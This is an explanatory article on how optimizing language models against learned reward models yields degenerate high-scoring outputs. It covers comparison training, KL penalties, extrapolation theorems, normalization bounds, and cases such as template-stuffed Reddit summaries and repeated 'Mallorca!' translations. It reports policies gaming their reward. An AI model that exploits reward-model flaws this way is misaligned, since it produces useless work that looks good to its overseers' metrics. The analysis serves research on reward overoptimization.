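# Degenerate high-scoring outputs found by optimizing against language reward models

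## Reward models and the ways of optimizing against them

A language reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer that response. Developers train a language model to produce responses that score high, or they generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. The first approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a central method for turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. If this training goes too far, it can produce text that no reader would approve of. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a German-to-English translation system to maximize an automatic quality score, and the system translated 141 test sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

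The score in that experiment came from a translation metric, a program that grades a translation, usually by comparing it with one written by a person. Instead of a reward model's score, optimization can maximize the score from a translation metric, a network that scores single steps of reasoning, or a language model acting as a grader. The term *learned text reward* covers all of these.

### Tokens, vocabulary and length

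Language models read and write text as tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and on Google's Gemma, with about 256,000. These vocabularies include words and word fragments in many languages and scripts, pieces of computer code, emoji, variations of whitespace, and control tokens, which carry formatting information and have no meaning for a reader. Most strings that can be made from these tokens are not language.

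Responses also have a maximum length. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens; Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, allowed 2,048. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible responses has about 10,460 digits. That is far too many to search exhaustively, but the number is finite, so for every prompt and reward model some response has the highest score.

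### Training from comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these judgments as a dataset. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the judgments. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B for prompt x as

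P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

Suppose the model scores two summaries of one post at 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 0.82. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller picks the other, the loss is 1.70 and the update is about 4.5 times as large, because its size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected summary (0.82 rather than 0.18). The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's, but it never reaches zero, and the formula sets no upper limit on scores.

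Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss unchanged. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, so only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. A score of 4 on a tax question and a score of 3 on a request for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. Researchers usually fix a zero point for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that responses from the starting model, before any training against the reward, averaged 0. Neither shift makes scores comparable across prompts. To show that a strange response scores high, researchers have to compare it with a sensible response to the same prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with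 answers from GPT-5.

The loss constrains the scores only on text that resembles what the labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues noted that their comparisons came from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries", and one of their checks shows that a reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs but unreliable on odd ones. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with one another. But when it compared a post's title with the same title printed twice, it scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 84.6% of the time.

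### Seeking a high score

Methods for finding responses that a reward model scores highly differ in whether they can reach text that the starting model would almost never write. Direct search over token strings and weakly constrained reinforcement learning can reach such text, but best-of-n sampling and beam search from a fixed model practically cannot.

In reinforcement learning the language model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Most set-ups charge a price for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give, the objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

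E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response drawn from π, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the price. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π favours text that π₀ makes improbable. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

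The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

How much protection the penalty gives depends on β. If the starting model makes a nonsense string 10³⁰ times less probable than a good answer, the nonsense becomes as probable as the good answer once its score is higher by 69β, because the natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is about 69. That lead is about 7 points when β is 0.1 and about 1.4 points when β is 0.02. When β is zero, any lead is enough. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs, and Zhang and colleagues did so in their attacks.

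This describes the optimum, which actual training may never reach because the algorithm learns only from responses that the policy produces. But each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, so a string that was extremely improbable at first can become likely enough for the policy to produce, through a series of intermediate texts that each earn slightly more reward than the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

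*Best-of-n* changes no weights. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The usual formula for how far this moves the distribution is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64 that is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The figure grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues put it at about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when no single response is likely, because the n draws then seldom contain duplicates. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. For a model that outputs only 0 or 1, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

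Best-of-n can select a response only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's probability under the starting policy. Sixty thousand draws will almost certainly not produce a string with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Reinforcement learning has no such bound. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, although the reinforcement-learning policy had a larger KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues concluded that one should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

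Beam search builds a response token by token. At each step it extends a handful of partial responses with every possible next token and keeps the best few. It usually ranks them by their probability under the language model, but it can rank them by reward instead, and Gao and colleagues list beam search among the variants of best-of-n. In the translation experiments of Yan and colleagues, beam search generated 12 candidate translations for each sentence, the metric scored them, and training shifted the model's weights towards the better-scoring ones. Beam search over a fixed model stays among probable texts, but when the scores feed back into the weights, the next candidates come from an altered model and the search can drift as it does in reinforcement learning.

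Direct search looks for high-scoring text without using a language model's probabilities. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, which takes about 128,000 evaluations for Llama 3. Scoring every two-token answer would take 16 billion, so for longer strings they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses the reward model's gradients to pick token substitutions likely to raise the score and then tests them. Zhang and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They used reinforcement learning, but a fixed mapping turned each token from the policy into a different piece of text before the reward model scored it, so the policy was searching through gibberish from the start.

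The meaning of a bad result therefore depends on the method that found it. If best-of-n with a modest n picks a useless response, the reward model has a flaw close to ordinary text, and everyday use will expose it. A string found by direct search proves that a flaw exists, but a normal training run might never encounter it.

### What counts as degenerate

A *degenerate output* is a response that both scores high on the learned reward and is so poor an answer that a reader would immediately judge it useless or defective. Such outputs tend to appear with *overoptimization*, the stage at which the learned score still rises while independently judged quality falls. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the model's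 score improves even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. One of his examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them.

Repetition also arises when no reward is involved. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) credits Holtzman and colleagues with drawing wide attention to this in 2020, when they showed that beam search and low-temperature sampling (which strongly favours the most probable next token) produce generic, repetitive text. An experiment in *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) illustrates how a loop sustains itself. The input repeated a sentence about a peaceful cemetery several times in a row, and with each copy the model gave the sentence's next word a higher probability, until another repetition was close to certain. The root cause is still disputed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can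 and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits in the trained network. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports a new form of the problem, in which models that write out long chains of reasoning can repeat whole arguments, which filters for repeated phrases do not catch.

So a repeated phrase is evidence against a reward only if the reward scores the repetition high, and it is stronger evidence if the repetition grew during training against that reward. The two causes can also work together. The "Mallorca!" translations came from the point in training where the metric, BARTScore, was highest, so they count as degenerate outputs. But BARTScore is calculated from another language model's generation probabilities, and Yan and colleagues suspect that it favours whatever is easy to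 generate, and loops are very easy to generate.

Fluent answers that mislead the reader are another distinct problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer, more flattering response may seem better "even to a careful human reader". Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, solemnly encouraged a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". A reward model that scores such an answer high may be predicting human approval quite accurately, in which case the fault lies in what people approve of. When a reward model scores a degenerate output high, its prediction is wrong, and anyone who reads the text can tell. Padding an answer with length or lists is a borderline case, which counts as degenerate once a reader can see straight away that the extra material adds nothing.

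Each degenerate output is a maximum of some learned reward, or at least the highest point that some optimizer reached. One explanation is that a network that fits a rising trend in its training data may continue that trend in a straight line outside the data, which would put its highest scores far from anything people compared. If so, the highest-scoring texts should be extreme in some respect, for instance as long as the limit allows. But a high score can also come from an accidental combination of tokens, or from a habit already present in the comparisons. Do the maxima in the documented cases come from extending a trend beyond the data, or from something else?

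## The argument that a learned reward peaks far from its training data

The explanation by extended trends begins with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a network component that outputs max(0, z), so a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. For a reward model that takes a list of numbers as input and consists only of ReLUs and weighted sums, the argument that the score peaks far from the training data has five steps.

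1. The network is piecewise linear. At any given input each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. The input space has no outer limit. Finitely many regions have to cover it, so some of them extend to infinity.
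3. Follow a ray, which starts at the origin and keeps going in one direction. Sooner or later it enters an unbounded region and stays there. From that point on the output is a straight line, a + b·t, where t is the distance from the origin and b is the slope in that direction.
4. If b is positive in even one direction, the score has no maximum. If the inputs have to stay inside a box, the maximum lies on the edge of the box once the box is large enough, because a piecewise-linear function has only finitely many heights at which it can peak in the interior, and the rising ray eventually passes them all.
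5. Human preferences contain rising trends, such as a liking for answers with more relevant detail. A network that fits such a trend probably has a positive slope in some direction beyond the data.

A *corner solution* is an optimum at the edge of the allowed set, where one or more variables take their most extreme permitted value. The argument predicts corner solutions unless the slope is zero or negative in every direction. A ReLU network can meet this exception. For example, the function −max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals −|x|, needs only two units and peaks at zero.

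A function of one variable shows how much depends on the last slope. Let

f(x) = x − 0.5·max(0, x − 2),

and suppose that the training data cover x from 0 to 4. The function rises with slope 1 up to x = 2 and with slope 0.5 after that, like a reader's satisfaction with an answer that keeps adding detail of declining value. On [0, 4] its maximum is f(4) = 4 − 1 = 3. On [0, 100] it is f(100) = 100 − 49 = 51. For any upper limit L of at least 2, the best input is L itself and the score there is 1 + L/2, so the limit alone fixes where the optimum lies.

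If the data had shown a decline after x = 2, the corner solution would disappear. With 1.5 in place of 0.5 the slope after 2 becomes −0.5, and the function peaks at x = 2 with a value of 2, whether the limit is 4 or 100. A harder case for the argument is

h(x) = f(x) − max(0, x − 5).

This function equals f everywhere on [0, 4], so it fits the training data equally well. But it peaks at 3.5 when x = 5 and falls to −44 by x = 100. Both functions are ReLU networks, so piecewise linearity is no reason to expect f rather than h. Step 5 therefore needs some fact about which function training produces when several agree on the data.

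### The theorems behind the argument

The third step is a lemma that every ray eventually stays inside one linear region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves it for ReLU networks in general. Each linear region is convex, so it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ray therefore can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

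Hein and colleagues' main theorem is about classifiers, which compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. It assumes that no two classes have identical slopes within any region, a condition they consider very weak. Then, as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the probability of one class approaches 1, because the gap between its score and each of the others grows in proportion to distance.

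The theorem is less alarming for a reward model, which has a single output. A classifier becomes confident far along a ray whichever class wins. A reward model's score eventually changes linearly along the ray, so it becomes extreme if the final slope is nonzero, but it may be extremely low rather than high.

The theorem also requires unlimited inputs, so Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They tested images anyway, multiplying every pixel of random noise images by the smallest factor that made the classifier 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for one of house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two classifiers of small photographs. They then set every pixel above 1 to 1, and the four classifiers were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.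 Multiplying by 28.1 pushes about 96% of uniformly random pixels above 1, so a typical image in that test was almost entirely white, near a corner of the permitted range. Training the networks to be unsure about noise cut the share of confident answers on these images to between 0% and 50.2%, but confidence still reached 99.9% when scaling was unlimited.

The lemma puts no limit on how far out the last straight piece begins. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly networks trained by gradient descent approach a straight line. Its first theorem assumes a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared-error loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, which means infinite width, a particular random initialization and infinitely small training steps. For an input t·v in any direction v, the change in output over a further step of length h approaches β·h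 as t grows, where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within ε of β, t has to be of order 1/ε, so the slope's deviation from β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

In experiments with real networks, the predictions began to follow a straight line almost immediately outside the range of the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case. In the one-variable example, this favours f, which continues in a straight line past x = 4, over h, which has a bend at x = 5 that is not needed to fit the data.

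The theorem does not determine the sign of β, and a straight continuation can be correct. A second theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that if the true function is linear and the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin, the network learns the function everywhere, given enough data. A learned reward that keeps rising along a line is wrong only if people's approval stops rising.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes how training itself can raise scores far from the training data. It studies value networks trained on a fixed set of recorded actions. These networks estimate the future reward of an action in a given state. A training step that raises the estimate for one action also shifts the estimates for others, and the neural tangent kernel measures how strongly. In a ReLU network, recorded actions are strongly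 linked to extreme ones, so raising the values of recorded actions also raises the values of extreme actions. A policy that maximizes value then easily picks an extreme action.

Modern language models rarely use plain ReLU units. Many use GELU, a smooth variant that outputs z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line when z is large and positive and approaches zero when z is large and negative, but a network of them can grow in both directions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3. Far from the data, its output rose on both sides, with a slope of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

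The signs of the input weights explain the two slopes. In that network, the 34 hidden units with positive input weights produced the right-hand slope, and the 30 with negative ones produced the left-hand slope. The simplest case is a pair of units with opposite signs, z·Φ(z) + (−z)·Φ(−z), which grows like |z| in both directions, although each unit alone grows in only one. Of 15 networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, and its output levelled off on the left. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

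The target in this experiment rises on both sides, so the network's rise is not evidence that networks overestimate distant inputs. This network's predictions were far below the target. The experiment does show that the tails stay straight even with a smooth activation function. Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks with no normalization and no limit on their output.

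Reward models are far from meeting these assumptions. They are deep transformers of finite width that start from a pretrained language model and are trained on comparisons rather than with squared error. Their attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the input, so the network is not piecewise linear even if every unit is a ReLU. Their inputs are finite sequences of tokens, which cannot move continuously along a ray. The claim that language rewards extrapolate linearly is therefore a hypothesis by analogy, and no theorem covers it.

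### The analogy with an image optimized for "dog"

Experiments on image classifiers give a separate reason to expect strange maxima. To see what a classifier has learned, researchers sometimes adjust the pixels of an image to make the classifier's output for one class, such as "dog", as high as possible. The result is not a picture of a dog but a tangle of patterns that may remind a viewer of a Dalmatian, and the classifier scores it above real photographs of dogs.

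Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of text because asking people about every response would cost too much. Nearly all possible inputs are unlike the text in those comparisons. An otherwise arbitrary function that fits the training data will almost certainly score some of these inputs higher than any good answer. Real networks are not arbitrary, because the architecture and training method favour functions that generalize sensibly to new inputs. But the highest-scoring input will be a good answer only if the network scores none of an enormous number of strange inputs too high, and a strong optimizer needs to find only one exception.

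Nonsense can get the highest score because there is so much more of it, even if the reward model correctly scores it lower on average. Suppose that scores for ordinary answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for nonsense have the same spread but a mean of −2. The best of a thousand independently scored ordinary answers will score about 3.2. The best of a trillion nonsense strings will be about 7.1 standard deviations above their mean, so it will score about 5.1. This result doesn't require any trend in the scores.

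The counting argument is that the off-distribution space is so vast that it contains some high scorer, which may be long or short and may lie anywhere, including close to the data. The extrapolation argument is that scores grow with distance from the data, so the best input is extreme in some measurable respect, and relaxing the limit on that quantity raises the top score further. If a string of five unrelated tokens happened to beat every good answer, that would fit the counting argument but would not support the extrapolation argument. If the top-scoring answers became longer each time a developer raised the length limit, that would be evidence for extrapolation. A developer who knows that scores rise with length can correct for length, but accidental high scorers have no common feature to correct for.

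There are two main replies to the counting argument. The first is that better reward models may be robust enough for their highest-scoring output to be good, or nearly so. This would require sensible scores across all possible outputs, not just resistance to small changes in ordinary ones. The second is that the search can be restricted. Researchers who want recognizable pictures from a classifier search only the images that a generative model can produce, and the KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect.

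The calculation also depends on how widely the nonsense scores are assumed to vary. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move toward a constant, usually near the best prediction it could make without using the input. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on data that differed from the training set to varying degrees. Unfamiliar inputs produced internal vectors that matched the learned weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer, until the network's constant terms dominated the output. If the nonsense scores in the calculation had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the best of a trillion would reach only about −0.6, and ordinary answers would score higher.

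This is evidence against both claims, but it is weaker for reward models than for classifiers. Under the comparison loss, every constant score is equally good, since it gives each pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss therefore does not determine whether the fallback score is higher or lower than a decent answer's score. Kang and colleagues also report that adversarial inputs, built to mislead the network, do not follow the pattern. Their results describe the average effect of data drift, but an optimizer searches for exceptions to that average.

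### Layer normalization and a ceiling on the score

The main architectural objection to endless linear growth is that transformers normalize their internal vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalization, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, multiplying a vector by ten leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalization therefore removes the distance from the origin, on which the ray argument depends.

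Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, turned this observation into a pair of theorems. Both are about infinitely wide, fully connected networks that gradient descent trains to convergence with squared error, and both describe the expected output, averaged over random initializations. Theorem 3.1 covers networks without normalization whose units are ReLUs or close relatives. For such a network there is a finite training set after which the expected output has no bound. Theorem 3.3 covers the same networks with at least one layer normalization anywhere in them. For every training set D and every input x,

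|E[f(x)]| ≤ |D| · √( C · max|y| / λ ),

where |D| is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest label in absolute value, C is a constant of the architecture, and λ measures how well the network can tell the training inputs apart. (The square root seems to be a slip, since doubling every label doubles the expected output, but the bound is finite with or without it.) An appendix extends the guarantee to GELU and most other popular units.

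The bound can be very loose. C is never smaller than λ, so with 60,000 examples and a largest label of 1, the theorem still permits outputs of 60,000. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the worst case, and in their experiments normalization did far more than the theorem guarantees. They fitted networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, using five random seeds for each. Beyond the edge of the data, networks without normalization extended the local trend in a straight line. With one normalization layer, the outputs soon levelled off, and the layer's position in the network made little difference. They also used 45,730 protein records to test networks trained on small proteins, which had to predict a structural measure for large ones. The normalized networks explained about 50% of the variance and the plain network 31%,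 although both kinds did about equally well on small proteins.

The paper's Proposition 3.4 shows that the guarantee can fail without the assumptions about training. It considers every setting of the weights that minimizes the training loss. Among these settings, the outputs of a network with layer normalization can be arbitrarily large, because the normalized vector has a fixed size but the training loss may not limit the later weights. The guarantee therefore depends on both the normalization and gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and does not reach enormous ones.

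Once a reward model has finished training its weights no longer change, and its own ceiling follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the model applies RMS normalization to its last hidden vector h, which has d entries, and that a linear layer then computes the score. The normalized vector is

u = h / √( (h₁² + … + h_d²) / d ).

The denominator is the length of h divided by √d, so u has length √d whatever h is. The normalization usually multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and the linear layer multiplies it by a weight. Call the products of these two numbers the effective weights w, and let b be the constant that the layer adds. The score is r = w·u + b. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

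|r − b| ≤ √d · ‖w‖.

With d = 4096 and effective weights of length 0.5, the limit is 64 × 0.5 = 32, so every score lies between b − 32 and b + 32, however unusual the text. In transformers, this bound depends on the final normalization because signals can bypass the earlier ones through skip connections.

Reinforcement learning already uses this kind of bound. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced layer normalization into value networks to keep estimates from diverging. *WOMBET* (2026), a method for carrying experience from one environment to another, also relies on it. Ball and colleagues give the bound as ‖w‖, which assumes that the normalized vector has length at most 1. Under the usual definition of layer normalization, the bound is √d‖w‖, which is 64 times higher for d = 4096.

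A range of 64 points rules out infinite scores but hardly constrains an optimizer, which only has to find an output that scores somewhat above the best honest answer. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5 points already means a predicted preference of more than 99%. A lead of about 7 points can overcome a KL penalty of β = 0.1 even for an extremely improbable string, and that also fits easily within the range.

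Nor does a ceiling on the score make the highest-scoring input sensible. A classifier's confidence can never exceed 1, and the classifiers of Hein and colleagues came close to that limit on clipped noise. The same holds for corner solutions. Take a hidden vector with two entries, (x, 1), normalize it, and let the score be the first entry of the result:

r(x) = √2 · x / √(x² + 1).

The score keeps rising as the input grows, but never reaches √2, or about 1.414. The best input on [0, 4] is 4, with a score of 1.372, and the best on [0, 100] is 100, with a score of 1.414. Because of normalization, moving from 4 to 100 raises the score by only about 3%, but the optimum is still at the far edge.

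Trained value networks show the same pattern. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports an experiment on four datasets of recorded behaviour from simulated control tasks, in which an action is a list of numbers within fixed limits. The researchers trained value networks on the recorded actions, then trained a policy to choose whatever action the network valued most. The average size of the recorded actions ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 of the largest possible size across the four datasets. For the highest-valued actions, the average ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 without layer normalization and from 0.94 to 0.99 with it. To bring the maximum back towards the data, the researchers had to shape the scores outside the data directly. They multiplied the rewards so that a network with layer normalization would distinguish more sharply between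 familiar and unfamiliar actions, and they trained the network to give its lowest value to actions far beyond the permitted limits.

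## Summaries and chat answers under prolonged training

In language models, the best-known early case of too much optimization against a learned reward comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization. With ordinary training, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labellers preferred to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. To find out how far a policy could be optimized before the reward model's scores became useless, the researchers trained policies with different KL penalties and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

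### Reddit summaries 250 nats from the starting model

For this test the researchers used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Some of the compared summaries came from policies that were already partly optimized, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its starting model. Training against this reward model moved a policy 3.8 nats from its starting model with a penalty coefficient β of 0.10, and 19 nats with a β of 0.05. One policy in the test reached 250 nats. The project's two final policies, trained against later reward models, ended at 14 and 18 nats.

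The summaries have at most 48 tokens, so a divergence of 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. In the geometric mean, the policy gave each token it wrote at least 180 times the probability that the starting model gave it. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to diverge as much from the starting model.

Labellers judged that light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences were negatively correlated with its predictions.

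An appendix to the paper prints eight summaries from the 250-nat policy. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight follow the same template: a statement that someone is behaving badly despite something, three question marks, a complaint about harmful effects, the non-word "thoghtwise" (sometimes in two parts), an insult and a plea for help. The policy uses this template even for a man who would like to learn gymnastics. Its summary has 34 words, compared with 17 in the human-written one, and it mentions damage to his academic progress and ends by begging for a change of policy.

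Any reader would reject these summaries, so they count as degenerate, but Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of each post. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post includes the request, so labellers often had reason to like a plea for help. The policy seems to have added one everywhere, sometimes two or three times over. In a separate check, the researchers took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added a question asking what to do. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 74.5% of the time. The smaller model was trained on the same comparisons as the one in the overoptimization test, plus later ones, so the earlier model probably had the same weakness. The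 added pleas therefore resemble the extension of a trend in the comparisons, but it is hard to think of anything there that "thoghtwise" exaggerates.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Quality soon stopped improving, and it peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE contains no neural network, so the fall in quality is not by itself a sign of how neural networks extrapolate.

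### Score curves with a stand-in for human judgement

Labellers are too expensive for hundreds of measurements, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these judgements to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

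The average gold score R rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α determines the early gain, and β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) determines how fast further optimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

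With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values picked for easy arithmetic, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a gold score of 3 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 1.10), or 1.14, at 9 nats, where d is 3. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β·log d, is zero. At that point log d is 2, so d is 7.39, the divergence is about 55 nats and the gold score is 1.48. By 250 nats the score has dropped to 0.76. At 403 nats it is back to zero, so the policy's answers are on average no better than before training, and beyond that they are worse.

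With larger proxies, α stayed the same and β became smaller. In the example, lowering β to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats and raises the peak gold score to 3.0. At 403 nats, a policy trained against the weaker proxy has lost all its gains. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both.

The KL penalty was no better than early stopping at preventing overoptimization. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run stop sooner along that curve. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given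 divergence.

The proxy scores kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. For best-of-n, ordinary sampling can produce this pattern without the proxy extrapolating linearly to text outside its training data. Suppose the scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 10 answers scores 1.54 on average, the best of 100 scores 2.51 and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. The values of d are 1.18, 1.90 and 2.43, so the ratio of score to d stays between 1.30 and 1.34.

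The fall in the gold score is harder to explain by sampling. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, selecting answers that score one point higher on the proxy still raises the gold score by half a point on average. Such noise makes optimization less effective but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data, which is the extrapolation argument of the previous section. They give the example of a proxy that learns from a limited range of answers that longer is better and applies this to answers of any length, and they mention very long answers in their other experiments. But they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause the fall. If a few bad answers get enormous scores by accident, strong selection will find them,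 as the counting argument predicts. The score curves fit both explanations.

### What the curves leave out

Score curves do not show whether a falling gold score comes from answers that are fluent but wrong, from padding or from gibberish. Gao and colleagues print no text from their reinforcement-learning runs. For one riddle, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, they do print the best-of-n winners selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

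| Samples drawn | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appeared among the first ten samples, but the tornado answer then scored higher. All the later winners are readable English, as expected with best-of-n. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, both scores rise when outputs exploit it, and the experiment records an improvement.

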